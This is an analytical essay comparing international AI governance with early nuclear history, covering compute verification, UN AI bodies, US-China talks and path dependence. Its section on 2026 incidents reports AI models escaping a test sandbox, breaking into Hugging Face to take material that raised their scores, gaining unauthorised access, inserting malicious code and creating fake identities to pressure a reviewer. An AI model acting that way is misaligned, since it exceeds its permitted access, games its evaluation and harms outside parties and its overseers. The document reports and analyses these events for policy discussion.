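Each country would begin by declaring its advanced chips, its large data centres and any training runs above the limit. The first declaration would be the hardest to check. After South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA spent about two years comparing the country's declared uranium with the records of its enrichment plants. AI inspectors would have to trace chips that companies had sold and resold for years before anyone tracked them.

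**Checking declared chips.** Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit suggested that each chip could occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the record.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of *n* chips would include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a developer secretly used 10 percent of its chips, a sample of 44 would give a 99 percent chance of catching it. If it used 1 percent, inspectors would need to sample 459 for the same chance. That is very few for a company with 100,000 chips, but the calculation holds only if nobody has tampered with the snapshots and every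 chip is on the list.

**Finding hidden sites.** In 1991 the IAEA learned how serious an incomplete list of sites can be. After the Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member whose declared sites they had visited regularly, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. The agency then sought wider access and began taking environmental samples. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up microscopic uranium particles years after the uranium was enriched there.

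Training a model gives off heat but leaves no radioactive trace, and a data centre looks the same after training an illegal model as it did before. Inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and informants. These could probably reveal a 150-megawatt site, but a 15-megawatt site would be much harder to identify.

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a plant leaves a shortfall in that plant's inventory. Copying a model's weights removes neither the original weights nor any chips, so a chip inventory wouldn't reveal it. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Counting chips can therefore limit who trains the largest models, but it can't control who obtains and runs copies.

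The amount of compute worth counting also shrinks over time, while the IAEA has used about the same significant quantities since the 1970s. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. After two years, a developer in the example would need an eighth of the compute, and could match the original run in 290 days with 1,250 chips and less than 2 megawatts. So the agency would have to keep lowering its limit, as an AI monopoly would.

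### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how countries had checked one another's compliance with several nuclear agreements. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking compliance with AI agreements could be made about as manageable if governments prepared in advance. They would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and to start an incomplete inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly in a crisis.

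In 2025 Baker and several co-authors set out six ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection. The methods are meant to be largely independent, so that a country would have to defeat several at once. But the group reported that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested, so most of the preparations that Baker's optimism had depended on in 2023 were still missing.

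Neither the United States nor China would trust a monitoring chip made by the other. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative released a paper on this problem in April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced a similar problem from 1996 to 2002, when they worked on devices that would check whether a container held weapons plutonium but show the inspector only a yes or no. They built working prototypes, but no treaty has used them.

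Emery-Xu and colleagues are less optimistic than Baker about verifying limits on advanced AI, and warn that some of the problems may have no technical solution. They disagree partly about what inspectors would be checking. Baker considers projects that use thousands of specialised chips, where the case for optimism is strongest. Verification would be much harder if dangerous models needed only a few hundred chips, or if the agreement limited how people use a model they already have.

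### Critics of the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn think the whole approach is mistaken. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. If models that anyone can download are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, countries will have little need for restricted chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather improve existing institutions, and they offer the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as better examples to follow.

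Their argument about the spread of AI in general is strong, but it is weaker against the 2023 proposal, which explicitly exempted ordinary models and covered only the few projects above a high threshold. They also make the nuclear case look easier than it was. Natural uranium turned out to be common, and the real obstacle was enriching it. Pakistan overcame that obstacle with stolen centrifuge designs and later sold the technology to others. The controls had serious gaps but still slowed many countries down.

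The disagreement therefore depends on how long a dangerous ability stays above the threshold. If downloadable models stay only some months behind those of the leading companies, inspectors at those companies could give the world a few months' warning to prepare for a new danger, but they could not stop the ability from spreading for long.

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI is "practically impossible" (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He cited the secrecy of the most advanced work, the huge number of users, and the ease of building AI into other systems. He is right about a ban on all dangerous uses, but the number of users matters much less if inspectors only have to watch the few places that can train the largest models. Secrecy remains a problem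 in either case, particularly where the military is involved.

### Who would act on a breach

The IAEA has sometimes caught a country cheating and been unable to stop it. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In 1993 the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

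The Council did impose sanctions on Iran from 2006, and a 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme until the United States left the deal in 2018. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month.

Enforcement would be harder in AI, because the leading developers are in two countries that can veto any action by the Security Council. Countries could instead refuse to sell chips to an offender, as Trager and colleagues suggest, or shut its companies out of their markets. They could also attack its data centres. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of such attacks would deter a country from trying to dominate the others through superintelligence. A country that expected to be attacked would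 have good reason to keep inspectors away from its data centres, just as the Soviet Union had reason to hide its plants in 1946.

Inspections could still be useful even if violations weren't reliably punished. The 1993 report on North Korea gave the country's neighbours 13 years' notice of its first nuclear test. But a warning about AI might come only months before the danger.

### The United Nations bodies

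In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution excludes military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They write an annual report summarising existing research, which may be relevant to policy but must not tell governments what to do. The panel has no right to enter laboratories or demand data from companies.

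The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners on how to regulate AI. The meeting could not make binding rules.

Pressure for something stronger grew in September. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). A week later world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, lists what happened over three days:

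- On Monday the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control.
- On Tuesday Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.
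- On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Aguirre addresses all his own demands to national governments. He wants each country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous research and exclude companies that do not comply. This avoids the veto, but only countries with large markets could put much pressure on an American or Chinese developer. Guterres is now stepping down after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance. A new Secretary-General could keep AI on the agenda but, as Guterres said in 2023, could not create an agency.

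### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have dealt with AI mainly through their trade talks. They held their first dialogue on AI through those talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

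Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. They agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version, which refers only to "AI". The difference is harmless for now, but it could matter if the two governments ever wrote a treaty. In 1947, for example, the delegates to the UNAEC could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant.

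Neither government has explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each country would tell the other. Governments addressed both questions for nuclear accidents in a convention adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Under it, a country must report any accident that could spread dangerous radioactivity across a border, and give the time, place and likely cause. A similar convention for AI might cover any case in which a developer's AI agents break into computers abroad or escape the developer's control.

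Governments also can't use the channel to warn anyone about incidents they haven't heard of. No federal law requires American developers to report incidents, although bills in Congress would. OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia that an agent had broken into the country's health portal.

Before the November summit, Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Hatz summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each country risked revealing sensitive information. General advice on testing should therefore be fairly easy to share, but detailed methods for finding a model's dangerous abilities would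 be harder to share because they could reveal what the model can do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

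But reports of this agreement rest on Bessent's account, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile strike whether an officer weighed the decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

### Comparison with the UNAEC and the IAEA at the same age

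The two UN bodies on AI were about 15 months old in early December 2026, and the agreement on the US-China channel was ten weeks old.

| Body | Age compared | What it could do | What it had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNAEC | 15 months (April 1947) | Propose a full system of control, including inspection and the elimination of atomic weapons | Sent one report to the Security Council, which returned the matter to it |
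| IAEA | 15 months (October 1958) | Inspect projects that it helped | Not yet applied any safeguards |
| UN scientific panel | 15 months | Summarise research on non-military AI | Warned that safeguards were failing |
| Global Dialogue | 15 months | Discuss AI governance | Met once, for two days |
| US-China channel | 10 weeks | Pass on alerts about incidents | No publicly known alerts |

The UNAEC had a much more ambitious task than any of the AI bodies, and the leading nuclear power had offered it a detailed plan. It still achieved nothing, which suggests that a broad mandate achieves little without agreement between the main rivals. The US-China channel is narrow, but it connects the main rivals in AI. They also set it up fairly early, whereas Washington and Moscow had no direct line until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

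The IAEA is the more useful comparison because, like the AI bodies, it began with very little to do. Its founders had at least written inspection into its Statute, so it could expand its work once the superpowers wanted it to. None of the AI bodies has a comparable text. Even so, the IAEA did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, nearly six years after governments signed the Statute. At that pace, inspections under an AI treaty signed today would begin in 2032.

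## How AI differs from nuclear technology in its first decade

The IAEA took years to start inspecting. Whether governments could follow that example, or any other from the period, depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences. The similarities include catastrophic risk, civil and military uses, rapid change and rivalry between great powers. Both also need scarce physical inputs: enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs, and advanced chips for AI. The similarities mostly explain why governments might want to control AI, while the differences affect how they could do it.

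### Private developers and everyday use

In 1945 the US government owned all the plants that could make material for atomic bombs. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. Poneman (2024) writes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the money and intellectual property in AI are also mainly private, and he thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

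Private ownership makes the Baruch Plan a weaker precedent for AI. Truman could offer to give up plants that his government owned, but a president today would first have to take AI models from the companies that own them. The later history of the AEC is more useful, because after 1954 the agency licensed private companies and its wish to see them succeed distorted its judgement on safety. The lessons about secrecy still apply, but now to companies. In 1945 Groves controlled information that other officials needed. Today companies hold most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House.

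*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. That seems sensible when companies own so much of the technology. But starting at home can limit what a country's negotiators can offer abroad, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did to American negotiators during the UN talks.

AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, and in 1946 it supplied none. The Acheson-Lilienthal board could therefore reserve dangerous work for an international owner without disrupting many businesses, and in 1953 Eisenhower could offer benefits that most countries did not yet have. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* finds a similar bargain hard to design for AI, partly because AI has no obvious equivalent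 of weapons-grade uranium. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

Klyman and Piliero contrast this with the "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work. The historian Röhrlich thinks those lines were never so clear. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line was, and India's "peaceful nuclear explosion" of 1974 is an example. Nuclear negotiators could rely partly on a physical distinction, because a power station can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb. AI negotiators have no such distinction to rely on, but they would still have to agree on a line and revise it as the technology changed.

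### The absence of a Hiroshima

When the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, they already knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI has not caused mass deaths, and Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may agree on global rules only after an AI crisis makes the danger of doing nothing obvious. They cite the agreements that followed the Chernobyl accident and the financial crisis of 2007–08. They accept that crises often produce bad rules, so they recommend drafting treaties now for governments to use when a crisis comes.

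Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues and want governments to start building an international agency immediately. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) is more pessimistic than Wilkinson and colleagues. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, he fears that even a disaster on that scale would not unite governments, because companies would still compete for profit and the United States and China for power.

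The nuclear record supports Garton Ash's fear. Stalin ordered a crash bomb programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. Governments created the UNAEC less than six months after the bombing, but it never produced an agreement, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved doubted that anyone could stop it.

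Because AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, a plan as radical as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report is less likely to become official policy within months. But countries still disagreed after Hiroshima about who should give up what first, and an AI disaster would not resolve that question either, so the absence of one matters less than it may seem. Drafting treaties in advance makes sense whether or not a crisis comes, as long as the drafts address that question.

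### The incidents of 2026 as warnings

AI has had smaller warnings. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It had put them in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved programs. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes what happened next:

1. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the download service.
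2. They used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reach the open internet.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have material related to the test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face and took information that helped them score higher.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate harm was limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage.

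In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. Garton Ash reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing the code.

These incidents are more like near misses at a reactor than like Hiroshima. They show how a serious accident might start, but people can still reasonably disagree about how bad it would be. The public depends on companies to disclose them. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the July attack, because laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had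 been happening inside the company "for a while".

The incidents had political effects within weeks. In September, the groups that signed ARI's letter to the Senate cited the incidents as a reason for binding standards. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a deliberate slowdown, according to Garton Ash. On 29 September a legal campaign group sued OpenAI, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. But senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

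In October the White House unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, and a senior House Republican backed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By December Congress had three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The incidents cannot explain all of this, because the first version of one bill dates from July. Congress had still passed nothing by early December, less than five months after the attack, but it took almost a year to pass a law after Hiroshima.

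Some observers distrust the reaction. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, considers it a bad sign that nearly everyone agreed on slowing down almost overnight. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the breach mainly shows how self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies, not that AI went rogue. This argument has some merit. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited high-risk systems, told Booth that a test environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed off, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Stricter isolation might have prevented the attack, whatever one thinks the models were doing. But the models found a flaw that OpenAI had missed and attacked a company outside the test, so regulators have reason to worry about the models' behaviour as well as their isolation.

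### Disagreement about the risk

In 1945 experts broadly agreed on what an atomic bomb could do, but disagreed about when the Soviet Union would have one. AI experts disagree about both the danger and the timing. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. It also notes that there are many sceptics. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent, but says he chose that figure because he has no idea how to estimate the real number.

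The members of the Acheson-Lilienthal board started with different views and thought the facts had led them to agree. A similar board on AI might study the same evidence for seven weeks and still disagree, so the example is weaker for AI. The scientists' April 1946 statement on denaturing is a better model, because it gave a range of times and explained what the range depended on.

Disagreement alone does not justify waiting, though. Truman's government had to choose a policy without knowing how long the American monopoly would last. It would have done better to ask which policies made sense under both the shortest and the longest estimates.

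### Military value and the missing threshold

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary because a country either has them or doesn't, and even one old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The military value of AI grows by degrees as its performance improves. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage.

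The contrast is weaker for the 1940s than for today, because the number of bombs and the means of delivering them also mattered. In 1946 the United States had too few bombs for its own war plans, and its nuclear monopoly had not helped Byrnes in negotiations.

The lesson of the 1952 test-ban proposal applies less well to AI, because AI has no counterpart to a detectable thermonuclear test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that some senior American officials did not want to believe the evidence of the first Soviet test in 1949. Superintelligence might be even harder to recognise than a nuclear test.

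The lesson about the order of concessions still applies, and gradual gains in military value might even make small reciprocal steps easier to arrange. But each country would find it harder to tell whether the other was ahead.

### The speed of change

Nuclear technology also moved fast at first. The first bomb test came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but governments took another twelve years to found the IAEA. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. If they are even roughly right, governments cannot take as long to build institutions for AI as they took to build the IAEA.

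The Modern War Institute suggests that AI's effects may come more slowly, because technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy. This is consistent with the forecasts in Croxton's article, because a company could develop a very capable system long before most businesses had reorganised around it. The danger from a system that can hack or carry out research by itself might arrive well before most of the economic benefits.

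Fast progress in AI adds weight to Bohr's main lesson, which was to start talking before the technology worked. It also makes any plan like Baruch's that needs years of surveys and construction before its main controls apply less workable.

### Systems that may act against instructions

A stored nuclear weapon does not try to escape. According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

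This difference weakens the case for international ownership the most. The ADA would have reduced the danger by keeping fissile material away from national governments. An international owner of AI could keep a model away from governments and companies, but would still have to control the model itself. Deterrence has a similar weakness, because threatening a government does not restrain software that the government no longer controls.

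Klyman and Piliero suggest sharing safety technology with rivals, and compare it to the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from arming nuclear weapons. Sharing makes sense, but the comparison is weak because a lock has to stop a person without the code, whereas the models in July found a way out that their developers did not know existed.

Reactors are a closer match for AI than bombs are, because a reactor can go out of control without anyone intending it. Even this comparison understates the problem, because an AI system, unlike a reactor, may look for ways around its safeguards.

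### Whether AI is in 1939, 1945 or 1953

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about which part of nuclear history applies. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) looks at the period before the first bomb and finds that many AI developers justify their work much as the Manhattan Project scientists did. Horowitz and Kahn reject the familiar view that AI today resembles nuclear technology in the years just after 1945. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from Eisenhower's 1953 speech and concludes that the United States needs clear federal rules to keep its lead and manage the spread of AI.

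| Date | Why it might fit | What would follow | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Nobody has built the most dangerous version yet | Decide whether to build it, start safety work early and check whether rivals are really racing | AI is already a mass-market product |
| 1945 | The technology has shown its power and a few developers lead | Offer international control before others catch up | No country has a monopoly and there has been no Hiroshima |
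| 1953 | Rivals have the technology and commercial use is growing | Share benefits in return for safeguards, and regulate companies | Most countries can already buy or download AI |

Much of this dispute comes from treating AI as one thing. Superintelligence is most like nuclear technology in 1939, because nobody has built it and scientists disagree about whether it is close. Even 1953 is too early a comparison for the models that companies sell today, because hardly anyone was using nuclear power then. A government could therefore regulate current products and negotiate about superintelligence at the same time.

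The 1939 comparison is also limited because physicists then knew what to measure to find out whether a chain reaction was possible, while nobody has a comparable measurement for superintelligence. Hatz and her co-author discuss one response, "if-then commitments", under which developers carry on unless tests reveal a dangerous capability specified in advance. This avoids having to choose a date, but it works only if the tests are reliable.

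AI has more than a billion users, so it is not in its infancy in the usual sense. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI was still a small part of the world economy, which makes its use less deeply rooted but does not make it new. By 1957 nuclear weapons were well established, while nuclear power barely existed. AI may be in the opposite position, with established consumer products and its most dangerous forms still to come. It is late to decide whether the public should have chatbots, but still early to decide how companies may use unreleased models or let AI run its own research.

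### Hatz's defence of the comparison

The fullest defence of learning from nuclear history despite these differences is Hatz's 2025 review. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for work in English, and followed up the references. She kept studies that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She left out those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular military uses of AI. The 43 that remained fall into four areas:

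- **Early development and governance**, including the secrecy of the 1940s and the failure of the Baruch Plan.
- **International security**, where scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon.
- **International institutions and agreements**, where many expect several overlapping bodies and not a copy of the IAEA.
- **Domestic safety regulation**, where one proposal would make developers show that risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must.

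Hatz draws on these uses to argue that nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and wider options even where the technologies differ. She adds that people can also learn from the differences by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The differences between AI and nuclear technology are a strong reason not to copy the IAEA, but not a reason to ignore its history. Some critics stop at the differences. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), for example, calls AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because it is software for mass use.

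However, the review shows what researchers use the comparison for, not whether it improves their conclusions. Hatz selected studies that draw lessons from nuclear history, so a study that found no useful lessons is unlikely to be among the 43. She also found that newer studies tend to compare AI with later stages of nuclear history, and warned that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

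### Objections that survive

Röhrlich agrees with Hatz that history offers lessons but no blueprints. Her warning about simple analogies still matters, because a mistaken account of history can lead to the wrong lesson. Someone who believes that Hiroshima frightened governments into cooperating, for example, may wait for an AI disaster to do the same.

Nuclear concepts can also mislead. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's security centre CISAC, argues that comparing AI with nuclear war revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It argues for a comparison with nuclear winter instead, in which damage spreads through connected systems in uncertain ways. This fits disinformation and failing infrastructure better than a sudden loss of control. Neither comparison explains how to manage a system that evades its operators, so nuclear history supplies few useful concepts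 for that problem.

Another objection is that the comparison encourages racing. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks it rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model. But she argues that the Manhattan Project framing needs more scrutiny, and that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by his department promising that the United States "WILL WIN". A Common Dreams opinion article argues that this framing feeds an illusion that countries become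 safer by outpacing their rivals.

These examples show that officials use the comparison to justify racing, but not that the comparison made them race. Companies would compete for customers, and the United States would compete with China, even if nobody had mentioned the Manhattan Project. Still, Hatz's defence does not fully answer the objection. It concerns what researchers gain from the comparison, while the harm would come from officials who use only the part about winning. She replies that policymakers already invoke the comparison, so researchers should keep examining it critically. That is reasonable, but it helps only if officials hear the rest of the history, including that Germany had decided against a crash bomb programme by June 1942 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

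## Which early nuclear decisions lasted

People who argue about whether AI is now where nuclear technology was in 1939 or in 1945 usually assume that the first decisions about a technology matter most. In 1980, the same year Collingridge made a similar point, the philosopher Langdon Winner wrote that once people have made their first commitments to a technology, "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes him to explain why it studies the first congressional hearings on AI.

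Social scientists call this path dependence, which means that earlier decisions limit or steer later ones. They call it lock-in when a choice has become hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists causes such as money already spent, organisational routines, the need to coordinate with others and small accidents. These can keep a bad choice in place for as long as a good one.

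### What happened to the decisions of 1945 to 1957

About half of the main nuclear decisions from this period still stand, whereas most should if early choices were as hard to change as Winner suggested.

| Decision | What happened to it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency runs the US programme (1946) | Lasted | Vested interests, and a compromise with the armed forces |
| Nuclear data are secret unless officials release them (1946) | Lasted | Legal inertia |
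| The IAEA both promotes and inspects (1957) | Lasted, and inspection grew | Later agreement, and a Statute that is hard to amend |
| Congress caps liability for accidents (1957) | Lasted, with changes | Vested interests |
| The US government owns reactors and fuel (1946) | Reversed in 1954 and 1964 | Companies wanted to enter, and Washington feared falling behind |
| The United States shares almost nothing with allies (1946) | Reversed in 1954 and 1958 | Other countries had built the bomb |
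| The AEC both promotes and regulates (1954) | Reversed in 1974 | Loss of public trust |
| An Atomic Development Authority (ADA) owns dangerous plants (1946) | Never took effect | No agreement between the superpowers |
| An international bank shares out nuclear fuel (1953) | Never worked as planned | Suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers |

Secrecy law lasted because it stays in force unless somebody acts. Officials may lose their careers for releasing a dangerous fact, but they hear few complaints for withholding a harmless one, because outsiders don't know what they are missing. Officials can still release a great deal without changing the law. In 1993, for example, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had kept secret.

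Civilian control survived partly because the armed forces got what they most wanted, which was custody of the bombs. During the 1950s presidents moved most of the finished bombs to the military, while the AEC kept the laboratories and factories, which the civilian Department of Energy runs today. The AEC and its contractors also employed almost everyone who could design a bomb, so moving the work back to the Army would have caused a lot of disruption for little gain.

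The AEC and the IAEA both had to promote nuclear energy and police it. Congress split the AEC by passing a law, but the IAEA still does both jobs. Splitting it would require amending its Statute, which takes a two-thirds vote and then ratification by two-thirds of its members. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. The IAEA's double role also has defenders that the AEC's lacked, because poorer members want technical help and suppliers want inspections.

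Congress reversed the rules on ownership and sharing fairly quickly, because the reasons for them had weakened and no other government had to agree. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the ban on sharing had lost its purpose. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States also wanted more help from its allies, which helped lead Congress to change the sharing rules in 1958. But the government did not privatise enrichment until 1998, because it had already built huge plants for its weapons programme and could sell their services to power companies.

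The ADA is the best example of an opportunity that closed. In 1946 it would have had to take over one country's plants. By the early 1950s it would have had to take over the plants of three countries, along with their bombs and the organisations that made them. Eisenhower's fuel bank has a distant successor in the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 for countries whose normal supply fails, but this reserve does not reduce any country's stock of weapons material.

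Some of the longest-lasting decisions were about equipment. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines because they were compact, and the AEC adapted the design for its first large power station, which opened in 1957. Manufacturers soon knew this type far better than any other, and most of the world's power reactors are still of this type. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that it became dominant because of this head start and may not have been the best design. Exports were just as hard to undo. Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor it had supplied to India after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the reactor ran until 2010.

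Nine decisions picked with hindsight cannot reliably show how often decisions last, but they do suggest why some do. Rules that one legislature could change were the easiest to reverse, unless hardly any outsiders could see their drawbacks, as with secrecy. Agreements among many governments were harder to reverse, and reactors and bombs were the hardest.

### The rules that came after 1957

The IAEA had the authority to conduct inspections in 1957, but there was nothing yet for it to inspect. Most of the rules that now limit the spread of nuclear weapons came later, usually because an event had alarmed governments.

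The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, dates the agency's first safeguards documents to 1961 and 1965. These documents covered only particular items, so a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and run a home-built one next to it without inspection.

The NPT closed much of this gap. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both feared a world with many nuclear powers, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. Under the 1968 treaty, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline.

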